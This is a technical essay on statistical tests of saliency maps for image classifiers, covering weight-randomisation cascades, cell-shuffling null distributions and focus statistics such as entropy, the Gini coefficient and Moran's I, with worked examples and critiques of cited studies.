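The medical-image classifier in *qZACH-ViT* is a small vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and lets each patch draw on information from the others. It computes evidence for the class at each of 196 patches and averages this evidence to get the class score, so the evidence itself serves as a saliency map. As described earlier, these built-in maps barely changed after randomisation according to cosine similarity, while the overlap of the top patches fell to chance. The paper ran the same test on five other methods, using four images from each of seven datasets:

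| Method | Cosine | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

Attention rollout tracks how information flows between patches through the layers, and its gradient version also accounts for the class score. RISE covers random parts of the image and records how the class score changes.

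Integrated gradients is by far the most sensitive method by cosine similarity, but the second least sensitive by overlap. RISE goes from almost completely insensitive by cosine similarity to the most sensitive by overlap. The paper's claim that integrated gradients is the most clearly sensitive under all of its measures contradicts the table, where only attention rollout has a higher rank correlation or overlap.

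The high cosines come from maps that are positive everywhere and fairly even. If the scores in two unrelated maps vary around their mean by a fraction v of that mean, the cosine between the maps is about

1 / (1 + v²)

For v = 0.2 this is 0.96, close to the figure for the built-in map. So two otherwise unrelated maps would have an expected cosine of 0.96 if each score were within about 20% of the average. Subtracting each map's mean before computing the cosine would remove this effect and give the Pearson correlation.

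Overlap is easier to compare with chance. The top tenth of 196 patches is about 20 patches, and two independent rankings share 2 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3. Averaged over 28 images, the overlap should be 0.10, give or take about 0.012. The built-in map and RISE are within this range, while Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and attention rollout are far above it. But the calculation assumes that patches are independent. Neighbouring patches usually have similar scores, which makes large overlaps by chance more common. Two random networks may also give high scores to the same patches of a given image. The paper compares each trained map with only one random map, so we don't know what overlap to expect between random networks, and the higher values don't prove that those methods failed.

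A low overlap doesn't prove that a method is good either, because noisy maps also overlap little. RISE used only 128 random masks per image, and its maps had almost no correlation (0.011) with the effect of covering each patch in turn. They may be mostly noise, in which case even maps from two runs on the same network would overlap about as much as expected by chance. The built-in map did better on this check, but its correlation was only 0.108. Random scores slightly outperformed the built-in map on another test, which restores the patches of an image in order of their scores.

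SSIM responds to the level of the scores as well as their order, so it can drop even when the ranking of the pixels stays the same. If the average score of a patch rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and every pixel keeps its rank in the map, the first factor of SSIM alone drops to about 0.47.

Researchers can also compare the backward calculations that produce the maps. *Playing the Network Backward* treats an attribution method as a set of paths from the output back to the input, each with a probability. If P and Q are the probabilities of a path in two networks, the distance between the networks' calculations is

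H = √(1 − Σ √(P · Q))

where the sum is over all paths. H is 0 if the two networks use every path equally and 1 if they have no path in common. Suppose the trained network's signal reaches a certain pixel only through unit A, and the random network's signal reaches the same pixel only through unit B. The two maps are identical, but H is 1.

The results were similar in ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer. When the whole network was random, maps from one version of LRP still had an absolute rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of all the methods tested. But the distance between the calculations had risen to about that of unrelated random networks. That distance is slightly below 1 because random networks share some short paths that end before the input. When the paper counted only paths that reach the input, the distance was about 1.

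So the calculation responded to the weights, but little of that response was visible in the map. The two measures were also only weakly related from image to image, with absolute correlations of at most 0.19. These results help locate the problem, but someone who relies on the map still can't see that the calculation has changed. The paper acknowledges that the maps fail the test.

### When only the classifier is random

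How much of the network is random can matter as much as the measure. Saini and Manikandan (2026), in *FedXCrop*, applied the cascade to MobileNetV2, a compact convolutional network that they had trained to recognise crop diseases from photographs of leaves. They used 40 photographs of apple leaves and measured the rank correlation with the original map:

| Random part of the network | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
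|---|---|---|
| Classifier (the last layer) | 0.392 | 0.746 |
| Also block 18 | 0.365 | 0.808 |
| Also blocks 14–17 | 0.291 | 0.321 |
| Also blocks 10–13 | 0.145 | 0.234 |
| Also blocks 6–9 | 0.178 | 0.202 |
| Whole network | 0.177 | 0.256 |

SmoothGrad's maps stayed much more similar to the originals than Grad-CAM's at the first two steps, but from the third step on the methods were close. Saini and Manikandan conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails and that low-level image structure determines much of its map. The numbers support the first claim better than the second. If image structure were responsible, the similarity should have stayed high when the whole network was random, but it fell to 0.256. The similarity dropped sharply when blocks 14–17 were randomized, so the map depends heavily on what those blocks learned and much less on how the classifier uses their output.

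The network's design suggests why. The last block produces 1,280 feature maps Aᵏ, the network averages each one over its 7 × 7 positions to get a feature Fₖ, and the classifier computes the class score as

S = Σₖ wₖFₖ

plus a bias. The gradient of S with respect to every position of Aᵏ is wₖ/49, so the Grad-CAM map is

ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵏ) / 49

Replacing the weights wₖ with random ones changes which feature maps count for the class and which count against it, and this directly changes the saliency map.

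For SmoothGrad, Saini and Manikandan used the size of the gradient and dropped its sign. The gradient at pixel i is Σₖ wₖ · ∂Fₖ/∂xᵢ. If the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation c, the average of its square is

c² · Σₖ (∂Fₖ/∂xᵢ)²

This is large wherever the trained features respond strongly to the pixel, whatever the class. The map of a network with a random classifier therefore shows what the trained features respond to, and the original map probably shows much the same. Dropping the signs causes part of the apparent failure, as it does with integrated gradients. SmoothGrad also averages out noise, which makes the two maps even more similar.

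*FedXCrop* also compares maps from different working models, which shows how high a correlation of 0.746 is. The paper is mainly about federated learning, in which several farms train a shared model on their own photographs and send only its weights to a central server. Saini and Manikandan simulated this with five farms and compared the resulting models' maps with those of a central model trained on all the photographs together. All of these models classified about 98–99% of test images correctly. The federated models' Grad-CAM maps had a rank correlation of 0.74–0.76 with the central model's, far above the 0.392 for a random classifier. Their SmoothGrad maps had a correlation of only 0.61–0.67 with the central model's, below the 0.746 for a random classifier. The comparison is rough, because the figures for working models come from 380 photographs of all the crops and not just apples. Still,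 it suggests that a SmoothGrad map is a poor guide to whether the classifier on top of the network works.

The Grad-CAM figures for the cascade may depend on which random weights were drawn. All 40 photographs show apple leaves, and the table gives no spread over different draws. If each step used a single draw, the same random classifier weights affected every photograph. By chance, those weights could emphasise features that respond to the middle of a leaf and so raise the correlation for all 40. Fixing this would take more random classifiers rather than more photographs, and these are easy to produce because they need no training.

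Comparison with many random networks would also help to interpret the paper's localisation results. The highest-scoring pixel of the SmoothGrad map fell on diseased tissue in 61.6% of images, compared with 32.0% for Grad-CAM. Saini and Manikandan give a chance level of 15.6%, the average share of the image that the diseased areas cover. This is the hit rate expected from a pixel chosen at random, but a random network may score higher because diseased spots contrast strongly with healthy leaf. If 99 random networks placed the SmoothGrad peak on diseased tissue in about 60% of images, the trained network's 61.6% would not be evidence of any effect of training. If all 99 had hit rates below 61.6%, the p-value would be 0.01.

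## How does shuffling an image's cells produce a null distribution?

Unlike a test against random networks, a shuffle test keeps the model fixed and changes the image. It makes many copies of the image, puts each copy's cells in a new random order, and computes a saliency map for each copy. Any statistic of the map can then be calculated across these maps to give its null distribution. One example is a focus statistic, a single number that measures how concentrated the map is. The null hypothesis is that the arrangement of the image's content does not affect the statistic.

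No published study of image classifiers seems to use shuffled cells as a null distribution for saliency maps, so this is a new application of permutation testing. The closest precedent comes from genomics, where networks take DNA sequences as input and a saliency map has one score per letter. *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that looks for stretches of DNA with high scores. Users can supply scores that the same network and attribution method produce for shuffled DNA, and the program uses them to set the threshold for a high score. Its default settings limit the influence of this null distribution, because the program moves the threshold if fewer than 3% or more than 20% of the stretches pass, until the share is back within that range.

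### The procedure

For images, the steps are:

1. Choose a set of reference images, a grid size g and a focus statistic F.
2. Run the model on each image, compute the saliency map for the predicted class, and compute F.
3. Cut the image into a g × g grid and permute the cells at random.
4. Run the same model and attribution method on the shuffled image, and compute F for the new map.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 B times with fresh permutations.
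6. Compare the original value of F with the B shuffled values.

Testing 500 images with 20 shuffles each requires 500 maps of the original images and 10,000 of the shuffled ones, or 10,500 in total. The plain gradient needs one forward and one backward pass per map. SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies needs 50 of each per map, or 525,000 forward and 525,000 backward passes in total.

#### The grid

The grid size determines what the shuffle destroys. Large cells can leave a whole head or wheel intact, while very small cells destroy texture as well as shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), which compared people with networks, used a 3 × 3 grid to suppress the overall shape of objects and a 6 × 6 grid to suppress local shape.

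A coarse grid also limits how small the p-value can be. A 2 × 2 grid has only 24 arrangements, including the original, so p can't fall below 1/24, or about 0.04. A 3 × 3 grid has 362,880 arrangements.

The shuffled cells should line up with the units that the network or the map uses. ViT-B/16 divides a 224-pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels wide. A 7 × 7 shuffle moves blocks of four whole patches, but the cells in a 4 × 4 shuffle are 3.5 patches wide and cut through some of them. The same applies to the units of a 14 × 14 Grad-CAM map.

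The choice of grid can change the z-score, a difficulty similar to what geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. Weighill and Williams (2026) note in *Measuring Spatial Clustering via Metropolis-Hastings Diffusion Distance* that regrouping the same data into different units changes the result, and that a checkerboard can become uniform. An experimenter who tries several grids and reports only the one with the highest z-score will overstate the evidence, so it is better to fix the grid beforehand or report the results for every grid tried.

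#### The reference images

Shuffling works poorly on some images. When a picture of a handwritten digit is divided into a 4 × 4 grid, many of the cells are blank, and swapping two blank cells changes nothing. *Learning Unbiased Permutations via Flow Matching* (2026) found a median of 5,040 arrangements that reproduce the same digit exactly, which is 7!, the number of ways to order seven identical cells. That still leaves about 4 billion distinct pictures, so repeats are rare. A bigger problem arises if the whole object fits inside one cell, because shuffling then only moves the object.

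#### The class

Shuffling an image may change the network's prediction. If the network labels a photograph of a beagle "quilt" after shuffling, the experimenter can compute the new map for either class. Keeping "beagle" is the better default because only the image changes. But if the beagle score has dropped sharply, the new map may be mostly noise, which is spread out and makes the original map look focused by comparison. A map for "quilt" explains the network's actual decision, but it changes the class along with the image. It helps to report how often the prediction changed.

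#### One null per image, or a pooled null

With 20 shuffles per image, an image's own p-value can't fall below 1/21, or 0.048, and the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 16%. Pooling the shuffles of all 500 images gives 10,000 null values but mixes differences between images with the effect of shuffling.

Suppose half the reference images are close-ups of dogs and half are distant birds. In the shuffled versions, the top cell holds 30% of the map on average for dogs and 60% for birds, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in each group. A dog photograph with a top-cell share of 60% has a z-score of 6 against its own shuffles. Against the pooled null, which has a mean of 45% and a standard deviation of about 16 points, its z-score is 0.95. A bird photograph with the same share, which is average for shuffled birds, also gets 0.95. Subtracting each image's own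 null mean before pooling removes this problem, though the spread of the null values may still differ between images.

### Why each model, method and dataset needs its own null

A null distribution computed for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 can't be used for gradient maps, which are much noisier, or for a network whose last feature maps have a different size. It may not even suit the same network on another set of photographs, because the objects may be larger or the backgrounds plainer.

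Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, show how much the chance level can vary within a single benchmark. Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA at short patterns called motifs. To see whether a map found the motif, Han and Kim take the stretch with the highest total score and measure how much of the motif it covers. If a motif of length L lies at a random place in a sequence of length N, the expected coverage by chance is

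L / (N − L + 1)

Across 268 transcription factors, the coverage expected by chance ranged from 0.0118 to 0.0427, solely because some motifs are longer than others. Coverage of 0.04 would therefore be about chance for the longest motifs but more than three times chance for the shortest.

The null distribution also depends on the model. In *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) used brain recordings (EEG) of 121 people listening to a story. A model called a decoder reconstructs a feature of the speech from the recording, and the correlation between the reconstruction and the real feature indicates how closely the brain follows it. One of the highest correlations came from a very narrow frequency band of the speech envelope (its loudness over time). This band carries almost no information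 about what the speaker is saying, but such a slow, regular signal is easy to match. Geirnaert and colleagues conclude that each decoder needs its own null distribution, because the decoder affects how smooth the reconstruction is. Attribution methods also differ in how smooth their maps are.

### Shuffling the finished map

Shuffling a map doesn't require running the model again, so 500 images need only 500 maps, however many times each map is shuffled. Shuffling can't test entropy or other measures that ignore position. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that these measures stay the same even when a map is scrambled into salt-and-pepper noise.

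If a statistic uses the cells' positions, almost any smooth map will look significant when compared with shuffled maps. Moran's I, for example, is high when neighbouring cells have similar scores. Weighill and Williams give its average under random permutation as −1/(N − 1) for N cells. Suppose a 7 × 7 map of pure noise is enlarged to 14 × 14 by copying each value into a 2 × 2 block. In every row, 7 of the 13 neighbouring pairs lie inside a block and match perfectly, while the other 6 are unrelated, so Moran's I is about 0.53. Shuffling the enlarged map's cells gives a mean of −0.005 and a standard deviation of about 0.05. The noise map therefore gets a z-score of about 10, purely because it was enlarged.

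Geirnaert and colleagues found a comparable fault in tests of EEG correlations, where one way to build a null distribution is to shuffle the time points of the speech envelope. The real envelope changes slowly and the shuffled one changes abruptly, so the shuffled one rarely matches a smooth reconstruction by chance. This method gave by far the narrowest null distribution of the four they compared, which makes weak correlations look significant. The analogy with saliency maps is close when the statistic compares a map with something else smooth, such as an outline of the object. For Moran's I the fault is slightly different, because shuffling the map destroys the smoothness that the statistic measures.

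In an example from genomics, *Monte Carlo Null Models for Genomic Data* (2014) tested whether binding sites for transcription factors fall inside genes more often than expected. Some regions gave significant results when the null model placed the sites uniformly at random, but none did at a false discovery rate of 10% when the null model kept the real distances between sites.

### Nulls that keep the map smooth

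Two of the alternatives that Geirnaert and colleagues examined are easy to apply to maps. A circular shift slides the whole map sideways or up and down, and whatever leaves at one edge returns at the opposite edge. Phase scrambling splits the map into waves, keeps the strength of each wave and randomly shifts the waves relative to each other. Both methods keep the map's overall smoothness.

Small circular shifts produce near-copies of the original, which gave the EEG data a null distribution whose mean was not zero. Getting 100 independent shifts of the speech envelope would require a recording of more than four minutes. A 7 × 7 Grad-CAM map has only 48 possible shifts, many of them near-copies. Phase scrambling can produce any number of maps, but it destroys sharp features, which are the starts of sounds in speech and would be outlines in a saliency map.

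Circular shifts and phase scrambling are suitable for testing questions about location, such as whether a map overlaps the object more than an equally smooth map would. They can't test whether the map is clustered, because they keep the similarity between neighbouring cells. Moran's I therefore hardly changes, and it doesn't change at all if cells at opposite edges count as neighbours.

#### Maps from other images

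Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. A map that always marks the centre will overlap many objects, even if it has nothing to do with the image. Circular shifts don't correct for this because they move the bright area towards the edges, where objects are rarer, so the original map looks better by comparison than it should.

The null can instead come from real maps of other images, which are as smooth as the original and have the same tendency towards the centre. For each photograph, one compares the overlap between its own map and its object with the overlaps between the other maps and that same object. With 500 photographs, each one gets 499 null values without further model runs. For speech, Geirnaert and colleagues prefer the equivalent null, which pairs the reconstruction with a real but unrelated part of the recording.

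Shuffled AUC, a measure used to compare saliency maps with human gaze, relies on the same idea. AUC is the probability that a point where someone looked has a higher score in the map than a comparison point, with ties counting half. In shuffled AUC, the comparison points are places where people looked in other frames. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) used this measure to compare the saliency maps of game-playing networks with the gaze of people playing the same games.

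Suppose 70% of all gazes fall in a central area that covers a quarter of the screen, and a map assigns 1 to that area and 0 to the rest. The map's AUC is 0.725 if the comparison points are drawn evenly from the screen, which looks like a fair match with human attention. If the comparison points are gazes from other frames, the AUC is exactly 0.5, which is chance level.

Han and Kim make the same correction for DNA, where researchers often cut sequences so that the motif lies near the middle. For a factor called CTCF, using the real positions of the motifs raised the chance level from 0.0385 to 0.0697.

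A null made from other patients' maps can overcorrect. It tests whether a map is specific to its image, but a map can be correct without being specific. In chest X-rays, for example, the lungs are always in about the same place, so faithful maps of different patients may look alike, and a faithful map would then score no better than chance against this null.

### Seams

The most obvious defect of the image shuffle is the seams between cells, where brightness usually jumps because the cells come from different parts of the photograph. As the example of the one-layer network showed, a gradient map can mark edges whatever the network has learned. Seams run all over the shuffled image, so they tend to spread its map out and make the original's map look focused by comparison. On a 224-pixel image, about 5% of pixels touch a seam with a 4 × 4 grid and 22% with a 14 × 14 grid. The effect reaches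 further in deeper layers, whose units respond to larger areas.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, explain that these overlapping areas make it hard to scramble an image without altering its local features. They instead used a texture synthesis algorithm, which creates a new image with similar local features but no overall arrangement. This avoids a grid of seams, but it is known not to work for ResNet and DenseNet.

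Shuffling an image's cells can create pairs of neighbours that didn't occur anywhere in the original. The usual shuffle for DNA avoids this by preserving how many times each pair of adjacent letters occurs. For example, AACAG can become ACAAG, because both contain the pairs AA, AC, CA and AG once each.

One possible control is to paint a thin grey border around every cell before shuffling, and to compute the observed statistic from the unshuffled image with its borders. The original then has the same seams as the shuffled images, and the versions differ only in how the cells are arranged. However, painting the outer 4 pixels of each cell removes about a quarter of the image with a 4 × 4 grid and three quarters with a 14 × 14 grid. The result also applies to the image with borders, so one should check that the saliency map of this image resembles that of the untouched photograph.

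A simpler check is to measure how much of each shuffled image's saliency lies beside the seams. If those strips cover 5% of the image but contain 20% of its saliency, compared with 6% for the same strips in the original, the seams have probably contributed to the result.

### Texture

Shuffling an image's cells is supposed to remove what the network relies on, but some networks hardly need the cells' arrangement to classify an image. Brendel and Bethge built a family of networks called BagNets to test how well a network can do without it. A BagNet computes the evidence for each class in each small patch of the image separately, then averages over all patches without using their positions. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, it still ranked the right class among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet,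 the earlier network that popularised deep learning for images.

Ordinary networks can behave similarly. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when Brendel and Bethge replaced the photographs with synthesised textures, which people found much harder to recognise. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, a standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its original performance after a 3 × 3 shuffle. The paper concludes that the heavy reliance on local shape in earlier convolutional networks comes from their training, not their architecture. Two networks with the same architecture, trained differently, could therefore respond differently to the same grid.

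The shuffle can be especially mild for vision transformers, which add a position code to each patch of the image. If every cell consists of whole patches, the shuffle leaves the patches intact and only changes which code each one gets. Without the codes, the network's basic attention layers would treat the shuffled patches exactly as before, so the shuffle's effect depends on how much the network uses position.

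When the network still recognises a shuffled image, the null maps keep some of the relation that shuffling was meant to remove, so a low z-score is weak evidence against the map. Han and Kim suggest running the model on shuffled inputs before computing any attribution, a check that also works well for images. If the shuffled inputs score as high as the originals, the task doesn't require the order. In a related check, their model for the factor TBP gave completely random DNA an average score of 0.983, against 0.745 for real binding sites. The TBP maps also missed the motif, covering 0.013 of it when chance was 0.053. The model probably didn't rely on the motif, so a map that missed it may still have been faithful.

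### When the map moves with the cells

The most serious limit concerns networks that find the same evidence wherever it lies. Write x for the image, P for a permutation of its cells and M(x) for the saliency map. Suppose that shuffling the image merely shuffles the map:

M(Px) = P M(x)

Mathematicians call this property equivariance. Entropy and the share of the top cells ignore position, so F(P M(x)) = F(M(x)), and therefore

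F(M(Px)) = F(P M(x)) = F(M(x))

Every shuffled value equals the original value, so the p-value is 1 and the z-score is undefined.

A BagNet that recognises a bird by its beak might put 90% of the saliency map in the cell containing the beak. Shuffling the cells moves the beak, and that 90% moves with it, so the map is just as focused as before. Because the test measures whether the map's focus depends on the arrangement of the cells, the map earns no credit, even though it is highly focused and faithful.

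In practice, the seams between shuffled cells disturb the map slightly, which can be worse than an undefined z-score because a small difference can get a large z-score. If the top cell's share is 0.900 in the original and averages 0.895 in the shuffles with a standard deviation of 0.001, the z-score is 5, even though the focus has barely changed and the seams could account for the whole difference. The raw difference is therefore worth reporting alongside the z-score.

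Equivariance means that M(Px) = P M(x), so the maps of the shuffled images are exactly the shuffled versions of the original map. For a statistic that uses position, shuffling the image therefore takes more computation than shuffling the map but gives the same null distribution, and the same excessive z-scores for smooth maps.

| What the map does when the image is shuffled | Entropy or top-cell share | Clustering |
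|---|---|---|
| Stays where it was | No change | No change |
| Moves with the cells | No change | Same null as a map shuffle |
| Spreads out | Original looks focused | Original usually looks clustered |

The first two rows describe very different networks and methods. A map that stays in place may not depend on the image, while a map that moves with the cells follows the evidence closely. Entropy doesn't distinguish these cases, but we can tell them apart by putting the cells of the new map back in their original order and correlating the result with the original map. The correlation is 1 if the map moved with the cells.

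Real networks fall in between. Even a BagNet is only approximately equivariant, because some of its patches cross a seam between cells. On a 4 × 4 grid over a 224-pixel image, a 33 × 33 patch that slides one pixel at a time fits inside a single cell at only a quarter of its positions. A 9 × 9 patch fits at 79%. Brendel and Bethge also measured how much parts of an image influence each other's effect on the class score. In VGG-16, parts more than about 30 pixels apart interacted little, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction. The image shuffle should therefore be more informative for those networks than for VGG-16.

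A mosaic of different photographs avoids this limit. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) uses the grid pointing game, in which the experimenter joins n × n photographs of different classes and measures what share of the map's positive part lies in the photograph of the class in question. For an even map, that share is 1/n², or 0.25 for a 2 × 2 mosaic. The BagNet that follows the beak would do very well, since the correct cell is known. But the other photographs can also affect the model's score for the class. In one mosaic with two dogs from different classes, the second dog's features influenced the score for the first dog's class, so a map that marked both dogs may have been faithful.

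### A test with shuffled pixels

One recent study went further than any grid and shuffled individual pixels, which destroys texture as well as shape. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, wanted to know whether larger networks have better saliency maps. As a side check, they took 32 photographs of cats and dogs for each of three random seeds, shuffled the pixels, and measured the distance between the maps before and after. Some of the average distances were:

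| Model | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.082 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.101 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.069 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | 0.030 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| ResNet-50, trained from scratch | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.026 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.082 | 0.019 | 0.030 |

Cedro and Chlebus conclude that most gradient-based maps changed only slightly, with larger shifts for Grad-CAM on the ResNets. If that is right, the result is damaging, because a map that stays the same when nothing recognisable is left in the image can hardly explain what the network detected.

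The distances don't establish this, however. They are ℓ2 distances, calculated by squaring the difference at each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root, so they depend on the size of the scores. Two unrelated maps of 224 × 224 pixels whose scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.00001 would be about 0.003 apart, the same as the figure for integrated gradients on ResNet-18. Without the distance between two unrelated maps as a reference, we can't tell whether 0.003 means hardly any change or a complete change.

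Other results in the study suggest that scale does matter. For the pretrained ResNet-50, Cedro and Chlebus show a Grad-CAM map that focuses on a cat's face before the shuffle and breaks up into diffuse hotspots afterwards. They say the map's match to the animal's outline dropped more than for any of the other four methods. Yet the average distance for Grad-CAM on this network is 0.030, well below the 0.082 for the gradient. And although the Grad-CAM distance for ViT-B/16 rounds to zero, the same kind of map changed a lot when they randomised ten of the network's layers and measured the change with a correlation, which doesn't depend on scale. Very small Grad-CAM scores would explain both results.

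They also report Cliff's delta, an effect size that compares two sets of numbers by rank. It was negligible or small in 24 of 30 comparisons. They say it compares distributions of distances, but each image has only one distance between its two maps, and they don't make clear what the second set is.

Even a reliable distance between the maps of the original and shuffled images would not show whether the maps lost their focus, because a map can change greatly pixel by pixel without becoming less focused. It can move with the shuffled content and keep the same entropy, or it can simply become fainter. Testing for a loss of focus would require computing a focus statistic for both maps of every photograph.

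## How is a map's focus turned into a z-score?

An experimenter has to reduce each saliency map to one number before comparing an image's map with the maps of its shuffled copies. Some numbers can't be tested with some nulls. Others give a z-score that is easy to misread, often because of confusion about which standard deviation to divide by.

### Four focus statistics

The statistics below all use each cell's share of the map. Add up the scores in cell i to get sᵢ, drop the sign, and divide by the total:

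pᵢ = |sᵢ| / Σⱼ |sⱼ|

The order of adding pixel scores and dropping their signs matters. For a cell with two pixels that score +5 and −5, adding first gives a total of 0, but dropping the signs first gives 10. Dropping the signs first makes noisy gradient maps look much more even, because the noise can no longer cancel. Grad-CAM can also return a map of zeros, which leaves the shares undefined, so it helps to count how often this happens.

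Suppose the nine cells of a 3 × 3 grid score 6, −4, 1 in the top row, 4, 2, −1 in the middle row and 1, 1, 0 in the bottom row. Without signs the scores add up to 20, so the shares are:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Bottom | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The entropy of the shares, which *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) calls the complexity of an explanation, is

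H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where an empty cell contributes 0. The grid above has an entropy of 1.83. The minimum is 0, when one cell holds everything, and the maximum is ln 9 = 2.20, when all the shares are equal. Low entropy therefore means high focus.

The Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality, runs the other way. Sort the N shares from smallest to largest, so that p₍₁₎ is the smallest, and compute

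G = Σᵢ (2i − N − 1) · p₍ᵢ₎ / N

This gives 4/9, or 0.44, for the grid, and 0 for an even map. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) and *H-Sets* (2026) both use the Gini coefficient of the absolute scores to measure how sparse a map is. *H-Sets* gives a maximum of 1 for a map with a single non-zero score, but the formula only reaches 1 − 1/N. The difference is negligible with 50,000 pixels, but with nine cells the maximum is 0.89, so Gini coefficients from coarse grids of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

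The top-k share is the sum of the k largest shares. For k = 3 it is 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.70, compared with 0.33 for an even map. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses a similar measure for language models: the top k words' fraction of the total positive score. But its entropy is based on exponentials of the scores instead of simple shares, so the result depends on the scores' scale. Scores of 2 and 1 become 0.73 and 0.27, while 4 and 2 become 0.88 and 0.12. With simple shares, both pairs become 0.67 and 0.33.

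Moran's I measures clustering, and is the only one of the four that uses the cells' positions:

I = (N/W) · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(pᵢ − p̄)(pⱼ − p̄) / Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)²

Here p̄ is the average share, 1/N. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if cells i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of all the weights. If only cells with a common edge count as neighbours, the 3 × 3 grid has 12 neighbouring pairs, each counted in both directions, so W is 24. Moran's I is then (9/24) · 0.0863/0.0789 = 0.41. If diagonal neighbours count too, as they do in *TopoLM* (2024), a paper on language models with a brain-like spatial layout, it drops to 0.25. Moran's I compares only neighbours, and Weighill and Williams warn that it can miss large-scale patterns.

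### What a map shuffle can test

Here are the same nine shares in a different order:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Middle | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Bottom | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Recomputing the four statistics gives:

| Statistic | Original order | New order |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Top-three share | 0.70 | 0.70 |
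| Moran's I | 0.41 | −0.15 |

Entropy, the Gini coefficient and the top-three share stay the same when a map's values are rearranged, so their null standard deviation is 0 and they have no z-score. A program may still print a meaningless z-score, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit through rounding and give a standard deviation of about 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0. Testing these three statistics requires a null that produces new maps, such as the image shuffle.

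Moran's I does vary with the order of the nine shares. Over all possible orders, it has a mean of −0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.23, so the original grid has a z-score of 2.3. As the previous section explained, this score may only mean that the attribution method produces smooth maps.

*TopoLM* applies Moran's I only to maps without a threshold, because setting low values to zero creates patches of equal cells and can inflate the result. In the example, though, setting the four shares of 0.05 to zero leaves Moran's I at 0.41. The risk is greater when the threshold removes a noisy background around a real cluster. Grad-CAM's ReLU is a threshold of this kind.

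A position test is more informative when the positions are learned during training. In *Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets*, Mostafa, Massoud and colleagues (2026) describe a program that turns a table of gene activity into a picture and learns where to put each gene. They found that Moran's I differed from its values for null layouts, and concluded that the predictive signal was clustered. However, the program draws each gene as a blurred spot, so neighbouring genes overlap and may get similar scores for that reason alone.

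### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two classifiers, A and B, receive the same photograph, and an experimenter computes the top-three share of each saliency map on a 4 × 4 grid. An even map would have a share of 3/16, or about 0.19. The experimenter then shuffles the image's cells 200 times and computes a new map from each classifier for every shuffle. The share for each shuffled map uses that map's own top three cells, so the null accounts for the statistic always using the largest values.

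| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed top-three share | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Null mean | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Null standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Observed minus null mean | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| z-score | 2.8 | 0.75 |

Model B has the more focused map, but its maps are nearly as focused when the image is scrambled. Model A's map is less focused, but its focus is much more unusual compared with that model's maps of scrambled images. This doesn't make B's map worse, because its bright cells may move with the evidence when the image is scrambled, like those of the BagNet that recognised a bird by its beak.

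The null values are estimates too. With 200 shuffles, the standard deviation is typically off by about 5%, so a second set of shuffles could easily change A's z-score to 2.6 or 3.0, which makes a second decimal place meaningless.

The same problem with raw values occurs in real data. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) studied networks that estimate from ultrasound how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. It measured how much of each thresholded map fell inside the heart chamber, which an expert had outlined on a 7 × 7 grid. To find the chance level, it scored random maps with the same support and threshold, rather than using the chamber's share of the area as researchers usually do. The chance level was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose chamber fills less of the grid. A raw overlap of 0.16 would be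 at chance for adults but about 30% above chance for children.

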